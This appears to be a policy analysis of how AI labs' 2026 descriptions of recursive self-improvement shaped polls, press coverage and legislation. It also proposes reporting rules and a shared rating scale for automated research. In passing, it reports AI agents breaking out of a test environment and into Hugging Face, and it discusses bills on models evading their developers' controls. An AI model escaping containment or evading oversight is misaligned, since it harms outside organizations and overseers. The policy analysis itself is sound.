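| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban | 19% |
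| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% to 21% for standards | 13% |

A proposed ban would stop companies from building AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. A supporter could accurately report that 63% of voters chose the ban, and an opponent could accurately report that only 21% did.

Voters could produce both figures without changing their minds. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% of them (63 − 21) preferred the ban to no regulation but didn't choose it over standards.

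AIPI found the same effect when it asked voters about local data centers. Voters chose a ban by 57% to 21% when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to follow safety rules.

Other pollsters have found similar differences. In Verasight's 2025 poll, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of adults favored pausing the development of AI that could outperform people at most tasks until there were stronger regulations. Respondents could only support the pause, oppose it or say they weren't sure. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* offered four options for the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while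 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Headlines saying that most Americans want a pause may therefore partly reflect the answers pollsters offered.

AIPI also asked people to agree or disagree with statements, without giving any counterargument. For example, 84% agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. The statement combines a claim about danger with a proposal, so a voter who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it has no good answer. The result therefore doesn't show that 84% of voters believe the risk is serious.

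The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has an interest in these results. It conducts polls to inform policymakers, and it announced in *New Polling* that "Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails." It also used volunteers from online panels rather than a random sample, though it weighted the results to match the electorate. To its credit, it published every question, so readers can see these problems. A 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland supports AIPI's broad finding. People found the argument that regulation could harm innovation reasonable, but majorities in both parties still favored all five AI regulations the survey asked about.

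The closest any poll has come to testing the word "superintelligence" is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023, gave 2,000 adults brief definitions of both kinds of AI. 57% wanted developers to wait until expert-level AI was safe and controllable, or never to build it, and 64% wanted the same for superhuman AI. The difference is fairly small, but it doesn't measure the effect of wording, because the poll wasn't an experiment and people were judging different technologies rather than different names for the same one.

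The same survey came close to asking about RSI. Few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which is roughly what would happen if AI became as good as human researchers and then rapidly improved itself. So in late 2025, before the labs' main announcements about RSI, most people probably didn't expect rapid RSI.

### Concern and trust in 2026

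Americans were uneasy about AI before they heard about recursive self-improvement. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's early 2026 survey, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. Nearly two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. The figure was 40% in 2023, so opinion has returned to an earlier level. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good. Much of the gap probably comes from the answer choices, because Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac also asked specifically about people's day-to-day lives.

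Answers to questions about extinction also depend on the wording. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 27% of voters in Jain's poll thought extinction was likely. These results can both be right, because a person can be concerned about something that has only a 5% chance of happening.

Few people trust AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in their leaders, and Gallup found that only 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. None of these polls measured how this distrust affects people's response to a lab's claims about RSI. Distrustful readers might dismiss the claims as marketing, but they might also find a warning more believable than a reassurance, because they don't expect a company to criticize its own product.

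Most of these results also come from the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, reports that people in Southeast Asia are consistently more optimistic about AI and trust their governments more to regulate it. People there could react very differently to the same announcement.

### Why a poll can't show the effect of a lab report

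AIPI began its poll six days after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. The poll can't show that the essay alarmed the public, because AIPI didn't report asking the same people the same questions just before the essay came out. A large majority may already have held the same opinions in May.

Changes in poll results don't by themselves show how the labs' publications affect public opinion. In mid-May, 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the figure at 65% in a poll that ended on June 1, three days before the essay was published. By October it was 64%, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Attributing these changes to whatever the labs had just published would imply that months of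 warnings about RSI had calmed people down.

Even polls taken before and after the essay could not separate its effect from that of other news. On the day AIPI's poll began, Anthropic's chief executive proposed letting the government block dangerous AI, and OpenAI had published its own policy paper the week before. The Annenberg center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came close to a before-and-after comparison by asking some of the same questions in February and March and again in June and July. Those surveys can show whether opinion changed over several months, but not why.

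AIPI's polls could also miss a large effect on the voters the essay reached, because their samples are too small. Suppose one voter in ten heard about the essay, and it raised support for regulation among those voters by ten points. Support in the whole electorate would rise by only one point. AIPI's margin of error is 4.2 points for one poll and about 5.9 points (√(4.2² + 4.2²)) for a comparison between two.

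For the same reasons, a steady poll result doesn't show that an announcement had no effect. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed between March and September, a period that included Anthropic's essay and OpenAI's intern announcement. Perhaps neither made a difference, or perhaps they worried some people and impressed others.

Journalists sometimes treat polls as evidence that AI leaders have influenced public opinion. According to the summary of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), a Politico poll shows that most Americans "are buying" AI leaders' claim that the technology could destroy humanity. But people can fear AI for their own reasons, and the Quinnipiac poll suggests that most of them don't trust those leaders. To find out how a lab's description affects public opinion, researchers would need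 to randomly give people different versions of it.

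## How lab claims reach lawmakers

Researchers have run randomized experiments on lawmakers, though with emails and briefings rather than lab reports. The results give some idea of what gets a legislator's attention and how much more it takes to influence a vote.

### Experiments on legislators

The largest experiment concerned AI policy. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and those sent to a comparison group gave only background on the think tank. Each email also stressed either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff measured how often offices clicked links to further resources, and whether they registered for and attended a webinar.

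Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the comparison group, and stories increased it by 34%, so the two worked about equally well on a highly technical subject. Offices also responded as readily to ethics as to competition. These percentages are relative and can sound larger than they are. If 5% of the comparison group had clicked a link, a 34% increase would raise that to 6.7%.

Clicks are better evidence of interest than opened emails would have been. Opening an email mostly reflects the sender and the subject line, and an aide may open one only to delete it. A click shows that someone in the office wanted to know more, but not that the legislator read the material, believed it or voted differently. A lab can get a meeting more easily than a think tank can, but it also has more to gain from the outcome.

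Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, measured whether briefing legislators on a bill made them more likely to cosponsor it. In an interview with Grossmann (2022) for *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he describes joining a Southern state legislature in 2015 as an unpaid intern for its veterans caucus. He prepared briefings on 16 bills, randomly picked four for each of about 75 legislators, and gave each legislator a short written summary and about 15 minutes of discussion. For every 20 legislators he briefed, about one more signed on as a cosponsor.

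Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 to see whether the information spread between legislators who shared an office. Combining the two years, he estimated that a briefing affected an officemate about 60% as much as the legislator who received it. That works out to one extra cosponsor among the officemates for every 33 briefings (20 / 0.6).

These bills were mostly uncontroversial and little known. One, which would have helped students in military training keep a state scholarship for longer, still failed because it cost money. Zelizer expects information to spread less on contested issues, where legislators already know more. If so, a briefing on recursive self-improvement (RSI) should have more effect before the subject becomes prominent, which supports Jack Clark's plan to reach lawmakers early.

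Members of Congress also take cues from colleagues who know a subject well. Christian Fong, interviewed for the same podcast, studied what happened when a member joined a committee partway through a session. Colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills then voted with them about four more times over the session, though they already agreed 73% of the time. A lab that convinces a few well-informed members may therefore also influence members it never meets.

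Public concern seems to reach Congress less directly. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. When the public tweeted more about AI in general, or about its economic side, members of Congress tended to tweet more about it afterward. More public discussion of AI's ethics didn't predict more attention from Congress.

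This is consistent with the email experiment, since an office may respond to an emailed ethical argument and still ignore thousands of similar tweets. Schiff warns that the timing of tweets is only limited evidence of cause. The data also end long before the labs' accounts of RSI, and the tweet categories are innovation, ethics and competition, with no separate one for losing control of AI.

### Routes from lab to legislature

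The most direct route is a private meeting. When Anthropic published its June essay, Axios reported that the company planned to talk to lawmakers about RSI in the coming months. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes a report that OpenAI's Sam Altman was in Washington as his company's June policy paper came out, meeting House Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries. Because such meetings are private, outsiders can't tell whether a lab repeats its published caveats in them.

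Public testimony leaves a record and lets lawmakers ask what a term means. Briefings to international bodies can work similarly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council in late September, days after OpenAI asked the United States to lead on standards for self-improving AI.

Labs can also influence the wording of a bill. By September 10, AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on a draft from Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). In July, Punchbowl had reported that disagreements with Anthropic were holding up a bill from the same three senators. Punchbowl's report is cited here secondhand, through Newsquawk, and relies on unnamed sources.

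The clearest link between people at the labs and a bill is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In August, Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Whitesides's office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the bill "responds directly" to the statement.

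Even in this case, the sponsors' announcement also cited an AI system that had broken out of its test environment in July and compromised another organization's systems. Whitesides and Harrigan might have introduced a similar bill without the statement, or without the break-in.

The influence of news coverage is harder to trace because lawmakers rarely say which article gave them an idea. In June, Senator Jim Banks asked the Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems, according to LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*. Anthropic's essay came out the same month, but LeoDex doesn't report that Banks was responding to it.

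### OpenAI's proposal to track self-improvement

On September 6, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI." Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants regulators to make labs publish their progress, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

In a policy paper published in June, OpenAI proposed that labs publish reports on how they track their progress, leaving out trade secrets and security details. Labs would also share their measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Independent assessors would periodically check the measurements using methods developed by CAISI.

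CAISI would need measurement methods before Congress required reports, because otherwise each lab would probably send whatever it already measured. OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers "lack reliable ways to measure progress" toward RSI, and wants CAISI to develop some urgently. An analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology argues more broadly that the paper reads like a list of obligations but is really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites."

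Tracking would also give the government information without the power to act on it. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would eventually evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The federal rules would replace state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI has described RSI to policymakers in two different ways, which is a bigger problem for anyone drafting the law. In June it said it saw "early signs" of RSI in existing systems, because AI was speeding up AI development. On September 9, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today." Agents could now do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days,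 but Lehane said this was "not recursive self-improvement," only evidence of where things were heading.

By the June description, those agents would count as an early sign of RSI. AI was doing more of OpenAI's research in September than in June, but the meaning of the term had narrowed, so a congressional aide who read both documents could reasonably wonder whether RSI had started in the spring and stopped by the fall.

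The choice of definition would change what labs had to report. If RSI means AI speeding up AI development, a lab can track its progress with imperfect figures like OpenAI's agent-workdays. If it means AI driving development on its own, the lab has to estimate how far it is from something that doesn't exist yet.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal that would let governments block the deployment of models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm." The framework would apply only to a handful of large developers, with fines tied to their global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic also asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law.

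In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also override some state laws.

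Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals in its June framework, but "imminent" is a stricter condition than "significant." A model could pose a significant risk of catastrophe over several years without posing an imminent one, and a slow loss of control over AI research might be such a risk.

AI safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company then said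 it would revise the draft.

The two bills are more alike than the backlash suggests. The table compares Politico's account of Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act summary from Rep. Trahan's office (*Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| When the government could step in | Foreseeable, imminent risk | Present or impending risk |
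| What it could restrict | Release or use | Development, deployment or internal use |
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department | Need a license from the Commerce Department |
| Deadline for evaluators to report an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Both would limit the government as well as empower it. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for such risks. But the largest developers would have to convince a licensed evaluator that their safeguards were adequate, even when no such risk was imminent.

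For self-improvement, the most important difference is what the government could restrict. A model that helps build its successor does so inside the lab, perhaps long before any release. The FRONTIER Act clearly covers that stage. Anthropic's draft covers "use," which might include a lab's own use, but Politico's description is unclear on this.

Automated research, the subject of Anthropic's most prominent warning of 2026, isn't among the triggers that Politico reported either. Anthropic's draft would therefore cover it only once it led to one of the listed dangers. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, so both companies had by then supported some form of outside evaluation.

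### September 2026 in Congress

The strongest reaction in Congress followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic after four months there. On September 8, just after leaving, he wrote on X that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Two current employees backed him up. Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years." Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

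The differences between these warnings are easy to miss. The end of the decade was less than five years away, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Coxon described what his colleagues believed *could* happen and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability as his personal view, and a figure just above 10% would leave an almost 90% chance that AI doesn't kill everyone in that time.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within days of the warnings, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

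President Trump, however, said he had no such concerns. The senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. One lawmaker's comment can't show how common this view was, but it does show that making a message more alarming can lead some listeners to trust the message less.

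The same lawmaker supported a select committee, saying it would be a waste for staff to learn extensively about AI when such a committee could "do that work for me." This is the cue-taking that Fong studied, and because of it, a few committee members' understanding of RSI could matter more than that of hundreds of their colleagues.

There is little sign that the lawmakers were responding to the labs' reports on self-improvement. OpenAI published its account of automated research on September 6, two days before Coxon's post, and Fortune covered it on the day he posted. Some of the lawmakers may have read OpenAI's report as well, but Solender traced the "frenzy" to Coxon and didn't mention the report. The posts that Solender and Reuters quoted were about extinction, and none of them mentioned AI building its successors.

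Other events make even Coxon's influence hard to measure. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks. On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition based its demands on the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and "multiple whistleblower accounts," and didn't mention self-improvement.

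Several of the proposals also predated the warnings. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Lieu already had his kill-switch bill. The Senate negotiators had been talking since at least July. Coxon's post may have given lawmakers a reason to promote ideas they already had. An approaching election gave them another, and many Democrats said they would tackle AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

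Congress continued to work on AI proposals for the rest of September but didn't pass a law. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators were discussing whether to require companies to design safe AI products. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. On September 23, Sanders unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence, along with a plan for a Cabinet-level AI department that Barrett (2026) described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

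By September 29, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. It was no longer clear that the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. As with Zelizer's scholarship bill, lawmakers' support didn't produce a law.

### The Burnham speech

On November 30, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction.

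Burnham's warning kept the "could" but added that the tipping point might be near, much as several newspapers had done with Anthropic's essay in June. The phrase "without human direction" is close to Anthropic's strict definition of RSI and further from OpenAI's looser one. Burnham may have taken the idea from a lab, from advisers or from the news, but the similar wording isn't enough to tell which.

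The speech led to plans for diplomacy before any new law. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), in Business Quarter, reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September.

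### Whose definition the bills use

None of the main US bills on these risks defines self-improvement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines 22 terms, but self-improvement isn't one of them. Rep. Trahan's office summarized a draft of the earlier Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and the summary's list of key terms doesn't include self-improvement either.

The FRONTIER Act instead identifies models by the computing power used to train them, and risks by the harm they could do. Its definition of catastrophic risk would cover a model that threatened to escape its developer's control and kill people, whether people or another model had built it, but not a lab where AI safely did all the research. This avoids an argument about what counts as RSI, but the government might not learn how much research AI was doing until the lab or an evaluator saw a danger.

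Whitesides and Harrigan's bill, now H.R. 10180 according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, is meant to fill that gap. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), uses "self-improving" only in the title. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, monitor AI's ability "to autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system.

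This wording is much broader than Anthropic's definition of RSI. A system can "facilitate" research by running experiments that people designed, without building a successor or making anything better than itself. The bill would cover almost every step on the five-step scale from writing code to building a successor unaided. That makes sense for monitoring, since a government that wants early warning shouldn't wait for the last step. But people could easily mistake evidence of a "self-improving" system under this bill for evidence of RSI as Anthropic defines it.

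The sponsors describe the bill differently. Whitesides's office says in its headline that the bill would "reduce the risk of superintelligent AI," though the bill's text never mentions superintelligence and only provides for gathering information. Harrigan, in a release carried by Capitol Releases, stresses that the bill would track AI progress "without putting new mandates on American companies."

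Harrigan's description is accurate because the requirements would apply only to developers that sign an agreement with NIST to have a model tested before release. Those developers would have to disclose, on request, how much they had used AI to develop the model. They could provide a metric they already keep "in the ordinary course of business," an estimate of how much AI did "without human review," or an explanation of how they made the estimate.

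The labs would therefore largely choose what to measure, even though Congress would choose the wording. If Anthropic reported its share of merged code and OpenAI reported its agent-workdays, NIST couldn't tell from those figures which company had automated more of its research.

The estimate of work done without human review would be more comparable, but it doesn't measure autonomy. If a researcher told an AI system exactly what to write and another AI system checked the code, all of that work would count as unreviewed, even though a person had made every important decision. If the researcher instead let the AI system choose the project and then skimmed the results, the work might count as reviewed. A lab could therefore report less unreviewed work while moving closer to recursive self-improvement.

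## How labs should describe automated AI research

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let labs choose most of what they measure, and existing laws give them even more freedom. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside labs or don't specify which indicators to report. For now, what the public learns about automated research depends mostly on how labs describe it.

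The misreadings of 2026 suggest six rules. In the table, "tested" means researchers have run experiments on the practice itself, though with texts about health or climate, not AI. "Inferred" means experiments on something similar support the rule, and "judgment" means the rule is based on argument and examples.

| Rule | Support | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Name the degree of automation, not only "RSI" | Judgment | Labs use the term differently, but nobody has tested whether naming the degree helps readers |
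| Match the headline to the evidence | Tested on readers, inferred for news | Headlines affect how people interpret articles, but the press-release trial was too small to confirm an effect on coverage |
| Put the main caveat beside the number | Inferred | A note beside a research summary helped people judge it, but nobody compared this with a footnote |
| Say what you counted, and against what baseline | Judgment | Arithmetic shows how far the possible readings differ |
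| Separate findings from forecasts, and give forecasts as probabilities | Tested for numbers, judgment for the rest | Numbers in the sentence improved people's reading of climate forecasts |
| Publish methods and allow outside checks | Judgment | Outside reviewers have found problems in lab reports |

### The rules in practice

Naming the degree of automation would have helped Anthropic stay consistent. In June the company wrote that it was "not there yet" on recursive self-improvement (RSI). By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that RSI was "starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). He used the term to mean AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. Claude improved over the summer, but the definition also loosened,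 so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the change in what Anthropic said. A description such as "Claude writes most of our code and runs experiments that we specify" avoids this problem.

Labs should use headlines to describe what they measured and leave scenarios for the text. Swapping "may" for "could" won't help, since readers treat the two alike. Bratton and colleagues believe that most exaggeration in press releases is unintentional and comes from trying to be clear and striking. If that's also true of AI labs, a checklist could help even if no one enforces it.

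It's better to build a limit into the claim itself than to add a separate caveat, which people can easily drop when they repeat the claim. For example, "merged eight times as many lines" limits the claim to lines merged. If a caveat is separate, it's better beside the number than in a footnote.

The gain in research can be much smaller than the gain in lines. METR (2026) modeled how much an eightfold rise in code might increase a researcher's overall output. The answer depends on β, the share of working time that went to coding before AI, and on how easily extra code can substitute for other work. In a simple case of the model, researchers spend the same share of their time on coding however fast it gets. The overall gain is then

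*U* = 8^β

*U* is about 2.8 if coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and about 1.7 if it took a quarter. A lab that reports the eightfold figure should therefore also report how its researchers spent their time before AI. Even these values of *U* may be too high, because in the model, every extra line of code counts as useful output.

Labs can also help readers by separating what research uses from what it produces. OpenAI did this in its November update by sorting its figures into inputs, process and outputs. It listed agent use under inputs, which makes it harder to mistake agent-workdays for finished research.

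Labs should separate forecasts from findings because forecasts depend on extra assumptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that "a naive extrapolation" from METR's October assessment put full recursive self-improvement (RSI) perhaps less than a year away. He labeled the extrapolation clearly, but his headline combines the measured speedup with the possible date. According to Globaia, the assessment found that AI was mainly assisting researchers and couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

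Outside checks can find problems that ordinary readers can't, including ones that rules about wording wouldn't prevent. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

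Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to check whether people at a lab understand its research, as well as checking the lab's numbers. An auditor would pick a piece of research and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the lab would have to stop developing that piece until they could. Auditors wouldn't need to check every piece. If one in ten would fail, 22 audits would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Nobody has tried such audits at a lab yet, but they would give "under human supervision" a meaning that outsiders could check.

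### Guidance from health and climate science

Medical researchers have had reporting rules for decades. CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomized trials, includes which outcomes the researchers planned to measure, how they chose the number of participants, and the trial's limitations. The UK's Science Media Centre advises journalists to report a study's size, type and main limitations, and to give absolute risks where possible. In climate science, the IPCC gives probability words fixed meanings.

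The advice to report absolute risks also applies to figures about automated AI research. A drug that "doubles" a risk might raise it from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or from 10% to 20%. Similarly, Anthropic could accurately say that the share of its research and development led by Claude grew more than 26-fold in six months, but "from under 1% to 26%" is much more informative.

A lab could follow all six rules when describing its figures and still publish only the flattering ones. CONSORT's rule about planned outcomes addresses this problem. If a lab announced in advance which measures it would report next year, readers would notice when one disappeared. OpenAI says it will keep reporting on its progress toward RSI but expects its methods to change. Whenever it replaces a measure, it could report the old and new ones together at least once, so that readers don't mistake a change of method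 for a change in the research.

Other parts of the health guidance fit AI labs less well. A health press officer can check a causal claim against the type of study, because researchers broadly agree that a randomized trial supports stronger claims than a survey of people's habits. There's no similar agreement about whether a count of merged code is better evidence of automation than a staff survey or a test graded by another AI system. Labs also divide their work differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

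### A shared vocabulary

The best available starting point is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks, and economists use it to track automation. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to be much use for AI labs, with tasks as broad as analyzing problems to find solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's version covers only AI research and has six categories:

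1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and tests, and keep the hardware and the service to users working.
5. Analyze experiments, models and how people use them.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Epoch AI divides these into more than sixty tasks. "Run," for example, includes watching a training run for problems and restoring it when something goes wrong. Each task also gets a rating for how much of it AI does:

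| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Gives occasional help, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates by doing large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads by doing most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

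OpenAI and Anthropic have each used part of this system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the six categories and found that every category grew between January and August 2026. Anthropic used the ratings, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes its method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D"). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude rated them. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none reached level 5.

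OpenAI's figures therefore show where its agents work, and Anthropic's show how much of the work Claude does. If each lab published a rating for each of the six categories, readers could compare the labs without knowing what either means by RSI. They could see, for instance, that AI leads in building but only assists in deciding.

Ratings would also work better than OpenAI's current measure, which counts the text that agents produce. Choosing between two projects may take one sentence, while rewriting a program takes thousands of lines. High-level planning could therefore remain a very small share of the agents' output, as it is now, even if agents made every important decision.

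A shared vocabulary can still mislead people who don't know the definitions. Engadget put "leads" in quotation marks in its September headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), but KSL used the word without them in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In everyday English, someone who leads a project usually sets its direction, which a level 4 system doesn't have to do, so "does most of the work on" would be clearer.

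Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and its ratings subjective. It points out that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. The ratings also don't show whether people understand the work.

For that reason, labs shouldn't rely on one scale. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics and argue they are most useful in combination. If AI were making more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work, the two trends together would be more worrying than either alone. Chan and colleagues also want labs to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up research on making models more capable.

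### One opening, rewritten

The opening of Anthropic's June essay shows what the rules would change. This version uses only facts that Anthropic or its co-founder Jack Clark had made public by then:

> Claude now writes most of our new code, but people still set its goals. In May 2026, it wrote more than 80% of the lines we merged into our codebase. On average, our engineers merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that almost certainly overstates how much more they achieved. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median guess was a fourfold increase in output, and we think the true figure was somewhat lower. Claude can run experiments we specify, and it has designed its own for a problem with a clear score, but it is still much worse than our staff at choosing which problems to work on. AI systems may eventually design and develop their own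 successors without human help, which we call full recursive self-improvement. This hasn't happened and may never happen. Jack Clark, who co-wrote this essay, personally puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. AI that could build itself might bring great benefits in science and medicine, but people might also lose control of it, and we don't think most institutions are ready.

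The new headline describes what Anthropic measured and gives the degree of automation, whereas *When AI builds itself* describes one of the essay's scenarios. The new headline is less striking, and editors might replace it with a stronger one, but they would then have to go beyond Anthropic's own words.

The paragraph about code uses the word "lines" and puts the warning right after the eightfold figure. It compares output with 2024, the baseline in the body of the essay, instead of 2021–2025. It also uses "on average" from Anthropic's introduction rather than "the typical engineer" from the body, because a few very heavy users of Claude could raise the average well above what is typical. It includes the survey result because readers will want to know about productivity and might otherwise treat the eightfold figure as a measure of it.

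The next paragraph describes what Claude can and can't do before mentioning the future. The original mentions recursive self-improvement before giving any measurements, so readers are already thinking about AI that builds itself when they reach the evidence.

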